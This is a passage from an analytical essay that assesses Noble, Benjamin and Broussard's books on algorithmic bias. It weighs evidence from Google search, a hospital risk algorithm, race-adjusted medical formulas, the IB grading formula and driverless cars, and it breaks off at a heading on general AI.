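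Google's later changes are also awkward for both sides. Noble reports that the results for "black girls" improved about five months after her *Bitch* article, though she doesn't claim that the article caused this. The improvement weakens one part of her argument, even if it can seem that no result would ever count against her when pornography is evidence of racism and its removal is evidence that Google could have acted sooner. If Google had needed the pornography for its profits, it would have been reluctant to drop it, and by her own figures the company's market value more than tripled between 2012 and 2017. Her suspicion that Google repairs whatever attracts publicity and leaves the cause alone still stands, and it can be tested. If she is right, related phrases and products that nobody had complained about should still show the problem.

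Noble told Education Week (2018) that results for Black girls had changed but that those for Asian and Latina girls were still a problem. Two years later The Markup entered "Black girls" into Keyword Planner, a tool that suggests search terms to Google's advertisers, and got 435 suggestions. Google's own filter marked 203 of them, or 47 per cent, as adult, and many of the other 232 would also have led to pornography. Searches for Latina and Asian girls, and for Black, Latino and Asian boys, also returned mostly pornographic suggestions. Searches for "White girls" and "White boys" returned no suggestions at all.

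Google removed the terms and said that its filter had failed, but it did not explain the blank results for white children. After the reporters got in touch, Google appears to have blocked every phrase of this type, which produced the same blank results. So perhaps someone had already blocked the white phrases and not thought of the others. That would be a different kind of unequal treatment from the one Noble describes, because the cause would be inside the company instead of in the links and clicks. Whatever the cause, the same association was still in Google's tool for advertisers eight years after the company cleaned up its search results.

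A later investigation by The Markup found a more deliberate inequality. *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021) reports that advertisers could not use "Black Lives Matter" or "Black power" to find videos for their advertisements, but could use "White lives matter" and "White power". *How We Discovered Google's Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements* (2021) adds that in an earlier test Google had let advertisers use more than two-thirds of a list of hate phrases. The public's search habits cannot explain a blocklist, so the finding supports Noble's emphasis on the company's own decisions. It should also worry anyone who wants Google to intervene more, because in this case Google's intervention caused the bias.

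### Dylann Roof and the evidence of harm

Noble's gravest example is Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black worshippers in a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in June 2015. In a manifesto, Roof wrote that news about Trayvon Martin, an unarmed Black teenager whom a neighbourhood watch volunteer had shot dead in 2012, led him to look up the case. He read the Wikipedia article and decided that the volunteer was not at fault. Then he typed "black on White crime" into Google. The first site he found belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group, and had page after page about murders of white people by Black people. Roof wrote that he had "never been the same since that day."

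Noble (2017) argues that Google failed him and the public. His search led him to lies that strengthened the racism he already had. It did not take him to any scholar of race or to the FBI's figures, which show that most violence against white Americans comes from other white Americans.

Nobody can check what Roof saw, because no public archive of past rankings exists. When NPR tried "black on white crime" in December 2016 and January 2017, WGBH reports, Google suggested the phrase after only "black on". The top five results included two white supremacist sites, though not the one Roof named. The most likely explanation, which Noble gave in Colorlines' *How Google Search Can Serve Up Racist Results*, is that the phrase tends to appear on white supremacist and neo-Nazi sites. Government statisticians seldom use it, so a search engine that matches words will favour the people who do, just as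 it favoured pornographers in searches for "black girls".

It is much less clear that the search made Roof a killer. The account comes from Roof himself, and his lawyer had an obvious reason to tell the jury that all of his motivation came from the internet. Many other people must have typed those words without hurting anyone. Pacific Standard's *Dylann Roof’s Fateful Google Search* notes that Noble doesn't assume better results would have prevented the murders, and that Roof might have scrolled until he found what he wanted. The case shows at most that Google answered a young man's racist question with ready-made racist material.

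Experiments offer firmer evidence, though of milder effects. Noble cites a 2013 experiment in which Epstein and Ronald Robertson rearranged search results about election candidates. The order shifted people's preferences, and 75 per cent of participants did not notice the manipulation. But the researchers deliberately biased the results, and ordinary search pages may not be so one-sided.

Studies of image search come closer to Noble's subject. Danaë Metaxa and colleagues (2021), in *An Image of Society*, compared search pictures of American occupations with the workforce and found that women and people of colour were underrepresented. Who appeared in the pictures also affected whether viewers felt they would belong in the job. Madalina Vlasceanu and David Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of Societal Gender Inequality by Internet Search Algorithms*, found that a search for "person" returned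 more men in countries with more gender inequality, which is what the mirror theory predicts. But they also found that people shown mostly male pictures of an unfamiliar job became more inclined to think of men for it, so search results can add to the inequality they reflect.

In *Online Images Amplify Gender Bias*, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) found stronger gender stereotypes in images than in text, and people who googled pictures of occupations ended up with more biased beliefs than people who googled descriptions. In 2025 Guilbeault and two colleagues reported that online images also show women as younger than men in the same roles. They found a similar bias in language models, which now write many of the answers people once searched for. These experiments are mainly about gender and jobs. None of them measures how a Black girl is affected by finding pornography when she was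 looking for something else, and Noble relies on older research about media stereotypes for evidence of that effect.

### Libraries, monopoly and public search

Noble's remedies draw on her training as a librarian. She doesn't claim that libraries were ever neutral. Their catalogues have misrepresented women, Black people, Jews and Roma, and Lo (2021), in *Biases in Law Library Subject Headings*, recalls that two law professors criticised the Library of Congress's subject headings, perhaps the most widely used in the world, in 1989. But a library publishes its headings, so readers can see a bad one and complain. Noble contrasts this with Google, where outsiders can't see how the company selects and orders its results.

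Noble therefore wants regulation, mainly by the Federal Trade Commission, and the breakup of the largest technology companies. American law makes regulation difficult because courts have repeatedly treated the ordering of search results as speech protected by the First Amendment.

Noble's claim that Google is a monopoly has found more support. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with it, largely by paying Apple and other companies to make its search engine the default. In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, found that Google also had illegal monopolies in the technology that websites use to sell advertising space. Neither case was about racism, and Mehta thought Google's search engine was the best available. But he cited an internal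 study from 2020 in which Google concluded that it could make its results significantly worse without losing search revenue. This fits Noble's view that competition gives Google little reason to look after people its results offend. Mehta's remedy, in September 2025, was milder than hers. He restricted the default deals and ordered Google to share some data with rivals, but did not make it sell its Chrome browser.

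Noble also hopes for search engines that don't depend on advertising. The Nation's *For a Public Search Engine* proposes a tax-funded one modelled on American public television, and *Designing digital sovereignty* proposes an open index of the web for the European Union. Public money would remove the incentive to please advertisers, but it would not by itself have helped the charity in the example above, which ranked below the pornographer because of links alone. *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* argues that ranking by links has favoured capital by changing the structure of the web over the long term. A public engine would need a different ranking rule, or librarians who could overrule the current one.

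Those librarians would then come under political pressure. Noble describes a campaign of about two years to make the Library of Congress stop using the heading "illegal aliens". The library agreed in 2016, but Republicans in Congress objected, and it did not drop the heading until 2021. The campaigners knew which words they wanted changed and whom to ask, which Google's critics usually don't, but public ownership also let politicians delay the change.

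## Benjamin: racial inequality built into technology that seems neutral or kind

Many of the technologies in Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* come from people who wanted to make something fairer. She therefore has less faith in good motives than Noble, who hopes that a search engine without advertising would serve people better.

In her introduction, *The New Jim Code*, Benjamin applies that term to new technologies that reproduce existing inequality but are promoted and seen as "more objective or progressive than the discriminatory systems of a previous era". She also discusses white supremacist websites, which reproduce inequality without seeming progressive, but she worries that they draw attention away from subtler tools. She judges a tool by its results rather than its designers' beliefs.

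One of her first examples is about names. In one experiment, job applicants with white-sounding names got 50 per cent more calls from employers than equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names. Computer scientists at Princeton found a similar preference in a popular algorithm trained on online writing, which associated white-sounding names with pleasant words and Black-sounding names with unpleasant ones. The algorithm had picked up the preference from the writing, so no programmer had to add it.

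Benjamin adapted the term "New Jim Code" from Michelle Alexander's book *The New Jim Crow*. Jim Crow was a character in an 1832 minstrel show that mocked Black people, and scholars later used the name for legal segregation in the American South between the 1890s and the 1950s. Alexander argues that mass imprisonment has created a new racial caste. The law no longer mentions race, but it allows discrimination against people with criminal records, who are disproportionately Black. *The Racist Roots of New Technology*, in The Nation, points out that both writers describe a biased system with a reputation for neutrality.

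Benjamin adds that criticism of mass imprisonment can help companies sell ankle monitors and crime-prediction software, because as more people object to it, they look for humane or objective alternatives. She also thinks a technology no longer has to be colour-blind to look respectable. Her example is a marketing company that sorts people into more than 150 ethnicities and presents this as a way to tailor advertising to them.

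### The four types

Benjamin divides the New Jim Code into four types. One, "engineered inequity", covers designs that explicitly amplify social hierarchies. The main example in her first chapter, *Engineered Inequity* (2019), is a 2016 beauty contest run by an organisation called Youth Laboratories. It asked entrants for selfies without make-up, glasses or beards, and a "robot jury" judged them on wrinkles, facial symmetry, skin colour and other features. More than 6,000 people from about 100 countries entered. The organisers were dismayed that all but six of the 44 winners were white and only one finalist had visibly dark skin.

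The software had learned to rate beauty from pictures that people had labelled, so it could pick up any preference for white faces in those labels. Benjamin finds the contest more sinister because its makers also hoped to assess people's health from their photographs. Rating pale faces as both more beautiful and healthier would come close to the old racist claim that dark-skinned people are unfit.

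The strength of this evidence depends on who entered the contest, which Benjamin doesn't report. If one entrant in ten had dark skin, a judge who ignored skin colour would have about a 6 per cent chance of choosing at most one dark-skinned winner among 44. If one in five did, the chance would be less than 0.1 per cent. The contest is also an odd example of explicit ranking by race, since its makers say they didn't want the result. China's social credit system, which she discusses next, is a better example of a deliberate hierarchy. She describes company apps that raised people's scores for buying nappies and lowered them for playing too many video games. But she expected a compulsory national score from 2020, and China did not introduce one.

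"Default discrimination" comes from designers who ignore the society around them. Benjamin's second chapter, *Default Discrimination* (2019), opens with Google Maps directing a driver in Brooklyn to turn onto "Malcolm Ten Boulevard". The software had read the X in Malcolm X's name as a Roman numeral. Benjamin acknowledges that teaching a computer to read Roman numerals was an achievement, but she argues that programmers chose which problem to solve and didn't notice an exception that would have been obvious to many Black New Yorkers.

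She treats such glitches as signs of how a whole system works. One street is weak evidence for that, because the same rule would probably misread any name with a lone X. A stronger test would compare the software's errors on streets named after Black and white people. Her more serious cases are police predictions and the questionnaires used in parole decisions. The questionnaires cover jobs, money and neighbourhood, all of which racism has affected, so she argues that they measure a person's exposure to racism without including a question about race.

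Benjamin (2019) uses "coded exposure", the title of her third chapter, to describe technologies that either fail to detect Black people or monitor them too closely. She traces the problem to colour film. From the 1950s to the 1990s, Kodak produced "Shirley cards", pictures of a white woman that photographers used as the standard for skin. The film could record only a narrow range of light, so camera settings that suited her skin left darker faces underexposed. Photographers could put more light on a Black child sitting alone, but this did not work when Black and white children sat together, as in class photographs after schools desegregated.

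Black parents complained about the blurry results, but according to Benjamin the industry only took full notice when makers of chocolate and wooden furniture complained that photographs didn't show their products well. Competition with Fuji in Asia also pushed Kodak to make cards with models of other races. This is the most convincing of her historical examples because the film got better at showing brown tones when enough paying customers wanted it to, which shows that the failure was partly a commercial choice.

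Polaroid's ID-2 camera shows the opposite danger. A button that boosted its flash helped the South African government photograph Black citizens for the passbooks that restricted their movements. Black employees of Polaroid in the United States led a campaign against these sales, and after seven years the company left South Africa. The camera's ability to photograph dark skin well therefore did not benefit the people in the pictures. Benjamin sees both dangers in digital cameras, such as a 2009 Hewlett-Packard webcam that followed white faces but not dark ones, and in face recognition.

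The last type, "technological benevolence", covers products that their makers offer as a cure for bias or cruelty. Benjamin argues that designers define the harm too narrowly, so a product can reduce that harm and still leave people under control. Her example in *Retooling Solidarity, Reimagining Justice* (2019), the book's last chapter, is Promise, a company backed by the rapper Jay-Z. Many people in American jails are held before trial because they can't afford bail. Promise offered to track them by phone app and GPS instead. A county could spend up to $200 a day to keep someone in jail, while Promise could charge $17.

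Benjamin admits that monitoring is better than a cage, but she calls it "a digital cell". Monitoring makes it easy to catch someone breaking a minor condition of release and send them back to jail. Its low price is also a risk, because a county could save money and still supervise many more people. The $20,000 a day that keeps 100 people in jail would pay to monitor almost 1,200. Alexander has given a similar warning about what campaigners call "e-carceration". In a passage quoted in Against the Current's *Punishing the Criminalized Sector of the Working Class*, she says that the new system may prove "more dangerous and more difficult to challenge" than the old one.

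Whether they are right depends on what would have happened to the wearers without the monitors. Someone who would otherwise have spent three months in jail is clearly better off with a monitor, but someone a judge would have released without conditions is worse off. Benjamin gives no figures for either group, so she shows that the danger exists but not how large it is.

### Abolitionist tools

The book's subtitle includes the phrase "abolitionist tools". Benjamin takes the word "abolitionist" from the campaign against slavery and from present-day activists who want to replace police and prisons with schools, health care and other support. She stresses that abolition means building new institutions as well as closing old ones.

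Her main example is Appolition, an app that turned people's spare change into bail money. Kortney Ziegler, a Black trans developer, suggested the idea in July 2017 and launched the app with Tiffany Mikell that November. They had hoped for 600 users and got 8,000. By the time Benjamin wrote, Appolition had raised $230,000, and local organisations had used the money to free more than 65 people. The courts return bail when a case ends, so the same money can free someone else.

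Appolition and Promise both get people out of jail. Benjamin prefers Appolition because it leaves no new apparatus behind, whereas Promise works with law enforcement and extends supervision into people's homes. She therefore judges a tool by whether it shrinks or enlarges the system, and gives little weight to its makers' stated aims. She applies the same test to virtual-reality job training for prisoners and doubts its value, because it may teach them skills but does nothing about employers who reject anyone with a conviction.

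Appolition passes the test, but it is very small. Benjamin quotes an estimate that American jails hold 700,000 people on an average day, most of them because they can't pay bail. Other tools in the chapter aim to change how people think. Kwon's *Race After Technology Book Review* describes one, the White-Collar Early Warning System, which maps financial crime and generates faces of likely offenders from pictures of mostly white executives. It parodies police software by casting suspicion on people who usually escape it.

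### The health-risk algorithm

A few months after the book came out, Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues published a much larger study, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, in *Science*. It was a harder test of Benjamin's ideas, and she wrote a commentary on it, *Assessing Risk, Automating Racism*, dated 25 October 2019.

The algorithm helped hospitals choose patients for programmes that give people with complicated illnesses extra attention, such as visits from specially trained nurses. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to give the places to the patients who need them most. The software scored every patient once a year, without using race as an input. It automatically put forward those in the top 3 per cent and referred anyone above the 55th percentile to their doctor, who could recommend them for a place.

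Obermeyer's team obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital, along with their medical records and bills. Outsiders can rarely compare a commercial model's scores with what later happened to people. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The Black patients also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

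The disparity arose because the company had fitted its model to predict the cost of each patient's care in the coming year. The model predicted cost well for both races, but cost is a poor proxy for illness when some ill people get less care than others. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist appointments, though more emergency visits. Obermeyer's team suggested several reasons, including difficulty getting time off or transport, distrust of doctors, and doctors treating Black patients differently.

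As with the lender's formula, leaving out race did not keep this difference out of the scores. Suppose two women have diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. One saw three specialists last year, and the other, who couldn't get time off work, saw none. The software's inputs include past treatments and bills, and in the old records people with few bills one year tended to have few the next, so it gives the second woman a lower score. That score may predict her bills correctly, but she is just as ill as the first woman and has had less help.

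The team then estimated the effect of a fairer ranking. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those the software selected automatically. Their share would have risen to 46.5 per cent if the hospital had kept replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. That figure is an ideal, because it relies on knowing how ill everyone turned out to be. The researchers also built their own models from the same kind of data. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the models predicted cost, and 26.7 per cent when they predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

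Finally, the researchers worked with the company, which confirmed the problem in its own national records of about 3.7 million patients. Black patients in those records had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The test used past data, so it did not show that any patient had received more care.

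### A bad target or an unequal health system?

The main lesson Obermeyer and his colleagues drew was about the choice of target, meaning what a model is trained to predict. That choice explains how an accurate, race-blind model could produce such a large gap. If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink when the company changes the target, and other tools that use spending to measure need should have the same fault. The 84 per cent reduction is strong evidence for the first prediction.

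In her commentary, Benjamin objected to the statement that Black patients "cost less" and wrote that the health system values them less. Her reading explains why the two women had different bills, and why a company could treat spending as an obvious measure of need without checking whether it worked equally well for everyone. She predicts that a corrected model will still carry some of the inequality, because its new target comes from the same system. A chronic condition counts only if a doctor has diagnosed it, so someone who rarely sees a doctor will look healthier than they are.

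These readings are compatible. Obermeyer's team explains how the model turned unequal care into unequal scores, and Benjamin explains where the unequal care came from. A hospital that accepts only the first reading might change the model's target and do nothing more, while one that accepts only the second might leave sick people off the list while it waits for a fairer health system. The evidence favours changing the target at once, then checking whether the selected patients get the same help.

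Benjamin's four types are also hard to tell apart. In a passage quoted by the Cooper Point Journal (2019), she writes that "engineered inequity" continues because designers "are not thinking carefully about systemic racism". In the book, however, she associates carelessness with default discrimination and describes engineered inequity as explicit. The reviewer Kendra Calhoun also uses the terms loosely. Her example of engineered inequity is Britain's automated passport system, which misread a Black woman's closed mouth as open in 2020. That sounds more like default discrimination or coded exposure. If Benjamin and a sympathetic reviewer can't keep the types apart, the types are more useful for finding problems than for classifying them.

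### Race adjustment in medical formulas

After the study appeared, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, and asked it to fix the problem or stop using the tool. Optum replied that cost was only one of many pieces of information it gave doctors, who should also use their own judgement. But Obermeyer's team had found that doctors using the scores corrected only a small part of the bias.

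The study also drew attention to older medical formulas that do include race. Laboratories estimate how well a person's kidneys work from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A formula from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in earlier research had higher creatinine at the same level of kidney function. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. A patient whose result was 18 before the adjustment could therefore join the queue if she was white, but if she was Black, the formula raised her result to almost 21 and she had to wait until her kidney function got worse.

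In 2021 a task force of American kidney specialists recommended a new formula that doesn't use race. The national transplant network banned the old race adjustment in 2022. The next year it ordered hospitals to find Black patients whom the old formula had delayed and credit them with the lost waiting time, an unusually direct form of compensation for a biased formula. By early 2024 more than 14,000 people had moved up the waiting list, with an average credit of about two years.

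The new formula also has errors. In the study that introduced it, the old formula overestimated Black patients' kidney function by 3.7 units and other patients' by 0.5. The new one underestimates Black patients' function by 3.6 units and overestimates other patients' by 3.9. By switching, doctors removed an overestimate that delayed Black patients' treatment but increased the overestimate for other patients, some of whom may now be treated later.

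Lung tests have also been adjusted for race. In 1999 a large insulation manufacturer facing claims from 15,000 asbestos workers tried to use "race correction" to limit what it paid. The adjustment was based on the assumption that Black people naturally had smaller lungs, so a Black worker had to show more severe damage to qualify as disabled. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended formulas that leave out race. The 2025 American guideline on high blood pressure likewise uses a heart-risk calculator that doesn't include race.

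Removing race from a model does not always help. In 2024 Anna Zink, Obermeyer and Emma Pierson found that adding race improved a model of bowel-cancer risk. Records of family history were less informative for Black patients, so a model that left out race was less likely to select them for screening.

American regulation only partly addresses this problem. From May 2025 a federal rule required hospitals and insurers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools with inputs that measure race, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule also includes a general ban on discrimination through such tools, but a hospital that searched only for race inputs would have missed the algorithm that Obermeyer studied, which had none. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping a separate requirement that makers of health-record software disclose how they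 built and tested their prediction tools. Dropping it would make this kind of discrimination harder for hospitals to find.

### Criticisms of the book

Benjamin anticipates the objection that she groups trivial things with serious ones. One of her examples is an automatic soap dispenser that didn't respond to a Black man's hand. It works by bouncing infrared light off the skin, and dark skin absorbs more of it. She knows readers may think this a distraction from software that sends people to prison, but she replies that a segregated water fountain would also seem trivial on its own, though it belonged to a system that included lynching. In her last chapter she says she is more interested in "connections" than in "comparisons".

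The comparison with the fountain is only partly convincing. The same governments that labelled the fountains also kept Black people from voting, whereas the makers of soap dispensers have nothing to do with sentencing. The two technologies may share a cause, that nobody tested them properly on Black people, and Benjamin's approach is a good way to notice that. But anyone with limited time or money has to make comparisons, as she does herself when she prefers Appolition to Promise.

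Kwon says that the book gives too little context for cases such as Promise, which may confuse readers. In *Discriminatory data* (2020), Edna Bonhomme mostly praises the book but finds it unclear how far technology can or does codify beauty. She also argues that understanding the New Jim Code means understanding how capital profits from sorting people.

Benjamin does write about money. She describes an Apple employee who asked why the team developing the voice assistant Siri wasn't working on African American English. The employee's boss answered that Apple's products were for the premium market. She also says that scoring systems can encode class, caste, religion and disability. But she usually mentions class only as part of a list, which leaves a gap in her account. A poor white patient who puts off seeing a doctor because of the bill will also get too low a score from a model that predicts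 cost. Benjamin accepts that technologies which harm Black people often harm others too, but she argues that Black people tend to be harmed first, so ignoring race is poor planning even for those who care about everyone.

Jackson Longworth, reviewing the book in *Science & Technology Studies*, notes that most of its examples are American and that it mostly treats Black Americans as a single group. Benjamin says that her subject must extend beyond national borders, and she discusses China, South Africa and Tecno Mobile, a Chinese company that designed phone cameras for African customers. The British passport system suggests that her idea of the "New Jim Code" does apply outside the United States. The history behind the name may not, since Jim Crow was an American system and other countries' inequalities have different origins.

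Longworth's clearest complaint is that readers drawn by the subtitle may be disappointed, because Benjamin describes successful projects and suggests audits but makes few general recommendations. Kwon agrees, adding that the toolkit is aimed at analysts and designers and offers ordinary users little. In Benjamin's defence, Longworth says the New Jim Code keeps changing shape, so any lasting solution must fit the form it takes at the time, and Kwon says no single remedy would suit every case. Benjamin also leaves things out because she thinks some resistance still needs secrecy. She recalls that Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, criticised people who revealed the routes others were using.

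These replies explain why she offers no universal solution, but she should still be specific about individual tools. Obermeyer's team could tell a company which number to change and how much difference it would make. A campaigner who had read only Benjamin would have known to distrust the software, and might have asked why some patients' bills were so low, but would not have known what change to request.

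## Broussard: computers are trusted with tasks they do badly

Meredith Broussard first asks whether a job needs a computer at all, whereas Obermeyer and his colleagues assumed that hospitals would go on ranking patients by computer and looked for a better target. In her doctoral thesis, *Investigating AI*, Broussard (2025) defines technochauvinism as the assumption that technological solutions are superior to other solutions. She wants people to choose the right tool for the task, which is sometimes a computer and sometimes a book. By the time she finished the thesis, Google Scholar listed 375 academic publications that used her term.

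Technochauvinism includes the belief that computers are more objective than people. Broussard's example in *More Than a Glitch*, her 2023 book on racial, gender and disability bias, is CompStat, a system of crime statistics that many American police forces adopted in the 1990s and 2000s. She argues that weekly meetings to go over the figures taught officials to believe in the numbers, which later made it easier to bring in predictive software. Technochauvinists also neglect cheaper solutions that need little or no software. Aggarwal mentions two from *Artificial Unintelligence*, buying schools more textbooks and spending on public transport instead of driverless cars.

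Broussard traces these habits to the narrow group of people who built the technology. One chapter follows Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, and the 1960s counterculture, some of whose members hoped the internet would be a new world beyond government. In Heath's summary, the field's mostly white and male members came to prize genius over hard work and shunned people who criticised new inventions. This history is the least convincing part of Broussard's account. It may explain where the belief came from, but a school district can buy bad software because it is short of staff and a salesman promises savings. Aggarwal thinks Broussard blames Silicon Valley for too much, including the national opioid crisis.

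### Predicting who survived the Titanic

To show readers how machine learning works, Broussard builds a model that uses facts such as sex, age and ticket class to predict which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic in April 1912. According to New York University's announcement of the book, carried by Newswise, the model was 97 per cent accurate, and a passenger's fare was the most important factor.

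The 97 per cent accuracy should be compared with the roughly 68 per cent that anyone could get by guessing "died" for everyone, since about 1,500 of the roughly 2,200 people on board died. It also depends on which passengers were used for the test. A flexible model can score very well on the people it was fitted to by memorising oddities, such as the exact fare one survivor paid, and then do much worse on other people. The announcement doesn't say whether the model was tested on passengers it had been fitted to.

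Broussard objects instead that no statistical prediction will ever be 100 per cent accurate, "because human beings are not and never will be statistics". She describes two passengers whose fates depended on how far they jumped as they fled the ship, which had nothing to do with their sex, age or fare. She is right about this, but it is a weak argument for human judgement, because a ticket clerk in Southampton could not have known how far anyone would jump either.

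Her example about insurance is much better. Suppose that in a sinking 40 of every 100 first-class passengers die, and 75 of every 100 in third class. An insurer that pays $1,000 for each death would expect to pay $400 per first-class customer and $750 per third-class customer, so if it priced by risk, it would charge the poorer passenger almost twice as much. Broussard calls this absurd because it penalises people for not being rich enough to travel first class. An insurer might answer that a single price makes first-class passengers pay for other people's risk. A more accurate model would not settle that disagreement, because both sides can accept the prediction and still differ about who should pay.

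### Philadelphia's missing textbooks

Broussard's work on textbooks began with her son's first-grade homework, which was to list some natural resources. He told her that oil, gas and coal didn't count because they weren't on the list his teacher had given the class. In an article for The Atlantic, Broussard (2014) describes how she then looked for a way to beat Pennsylvania's standardised tests. She designed software with a team of developers, visited schools and talked to teachers, and after six months she concluded that the way to beat the tests was to read the textbook that contained the answers.

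The same few companies wrote the tests and published the textbooks. A 2009 test question asked third-graders to write a three-digit even number and explain how they got it. One child gave a correct answer but not the reasoning the examiners wanted, and got one point out of two. *Everyday Math*, the textbook series used in most of Philadelphia's elementary schools, drilled pupils in that kind of reasoning.

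Broussard wanted to know which schools had the books they needed. The district could not tell her which curriculum each school used, so she wrote a program that worked it out from the inventory and compared the number of books with the number of pupils. The average school had 27 per cent of the books in the recommended curriculum, and at least ten schools had none. Tilden Middle School had 42 reading textbooks for 117 eighth-graders. Each copy cost $114.75, but the school received only $30.30 per pupil that year for books in all subjects. The 75 missing copies would have cost about $8,600, more than twice the eighth grade's book allowance. The district cut the allowance to zero the following year.

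The inventory itself was unreliable. It listed no copies of a calculus textbook at one school, where Broussard and a teacher found 24 new ones in a box in a locked office. The district had created the electronic system after a student said at a public meeting in 2009, "I don't have a book." But budget cuts had removed many of the staff who might have kept it up to date. The official responsible for supplies was relying on a spreadsheet and on checklists that principals filled in when Broussard visited him.

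She shows convincingly that a database is of little use without people to maintain it. Her case that missing books caused the low scores is weaker. Tilden's average reading score was 29.4 per cent, compared with 57.9 per cent across the district. But its 42 books for 117 pupils come to 36 per cent, which is better than the 27 per cent she gives for the average school, though that figure covers every subject. Poverty alone could also lower test scores, and 79 per cent of the district's pupils qualified for subsidised lunches. The Philadelphia Citizen reports Broussard's caution that the right textbooks would not magically raise scores, but in the book's introduction she calls a book in a child's hands "quite effective". The district could have tested whether books raise scores by buying them for half its schools, chosen by lottery, and comparing the results a year later.

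Broussard still found computers useful. She needed one to discover the shortage, and she writes that nobody could keep track of millions of books without technology and enough people to run it. Her software identified schools whose numbers didn't add up, and she drew her own conclusions by going to look in the cupboards.

### Grades for exams that nobody sat

*More Than a Glitch* includes the case of the International Baccalaureate (IB), which awards a secondary-school diploma that universities in many countries accept. The IB cancelled its exams in May 2020 because of the pandemic and used a formula to produce the grades instead. Times Higher Education's *Controversy erupts over final International Baccalaureate results* (2020) put the number of students at nearly 175,000, including 89,000 in the United States.

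Anton Ovchinnikov, a business professor whose daughter was one of them, explained the plan to Wu (2020) in *AI is not the enemy here*. The IB would adjust each student's predicted grade according to how accurate the teachers and schools were at predicting. IB grades run from 1 to 7. Suppose two students at different schools both have a predicted 6. The first school's predictions have usually been right, so its student keeps her 6. The second school's have usually been a grade too high, so its student gets a 5, even if his teacher was right about him.

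Some of the results were strange. Asher-Schapiro (2020) reported in *Global exam grading algorithm under fire for suspected bias* that Isabel Castaneda, one of the best students at her public school in Colorado, failed several courses, including high-level Spanish, even though Spanish is her native language. WIRED's *Meet the Secret Algorithm That's Keeping Students Out of College* (2020) described Anahita Nagpal, a student in Germany whose offer from New York University depended on her results. She scored lower than expected and feared losing her place to train as a doctor.

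The IB insisted that its model was not an algorithm and said that average scores were in line with earlier years, according to Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities*. But average scores can't show whether Castaneda's grade was fair. If a formula lowers her Spanish result by two grades and raises two other students' results by one grade each, the average stays the same and she still fails Spanish.

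Broussard argues that the system was biased and that lower-income students lost college places or credit because of it. This is plausible, because a school's past record could act as a proxy for its pupils' income. But the IB refused to publish the model, which made it hard for outsiders to measure any such effect. Ovchinnikov also faults the appeals procedure, because students who appealed could at first only have their work marked again. Sarah Wysocki had been in a similar position in Washington, where the panel that heard her appeal refused to consider the possibility of cheating.

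In a New York Times article that September, Broussard concluded that "Algorithms should not be used to assign student grades", as GC Digital Initiatives' *When Algorithms Give Real Students Imaginary Grades* reports. A good reason for her rule is that a forecast gives students no chance to do better than their teachers expect. But the IB had to award grades somehow, and using teachers' predictions unadjusted would have rewarded students whose teachers were generous. The formula might have been the least bad choice if the IB had tested it on the previous year's students, who had both predictions and exam results, and published how often it was wrong by a grade or more.

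### Driverless cars

In these cases Broussard criticises institutions that relied too much on a number or a database. She also forecasts what computers will be able to do, and several of those forecasts now look wrong.

Broussard first rode in a self-driving car in 2007, and writes that it nearly killed her in a Boeing car park. In the book she says that a self-driving school bus is "guaranteed to crash". Altschuler reports in a mostly critical review, *Meredith Broussard’s ‘Artificial Unintelligence’*, that she insists such cars will never be safe. Events seemed to support her at first. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Arizona with her bicycle. Broussard called such a death inevitable in an article about it for The Atlantic, which Nextgov republished as *Self-Driving Cars Still Don't Know How to See* (2018).

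A human-driven bus is also guaranteed to crash if it stays on the road long enough, so the useful comparison is between crash rates. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that the driverless taxi company Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. Broussard's forecast that these cars would never be safe was wrong, at least for city streets.

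The cars still have trouble with unusual situations. Fortune also reported that California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

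According to Aggarwal, Broussard argues that computers are fundamentally unable to resolve rare cases, so people must stay involved. The freeway incidents fit the claim about rare cases. But Broussard underestimated how much safer a car could be on ordinary journeys while still making mistakes that few human drivers would make. Injuries on ordinary journeys are also the larger problem.

This weakens her ethical argument too. In *The trolley problem* (Broussard, 2019), a passage from the book, she discusses a Mercedes manager who said that a driverless car should save the person inside it. She asks why anyone would want to walk or cycle near software designed to choose a victim, and writes that in a self-driving car "death is a feature, not a bug". But such a choice can come up only when a crash is already unavoidable, so a cyclist who wants to stay alive should care much more about how often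 the cars crash. Broussard is right that programmers shouldn't decide privately whom the car saves, and a good safety record doesn't give them that authority.

Some critics also say that driverless cars are worse at detecting people of colour, which would make them an example of Benjamin's "coded exposure". The Argument's *No, Waymos aren't racist* traced a recent version of this claim in The Atlantic and found that it "appears to be entirely false".

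### Is general AI still imaginary?
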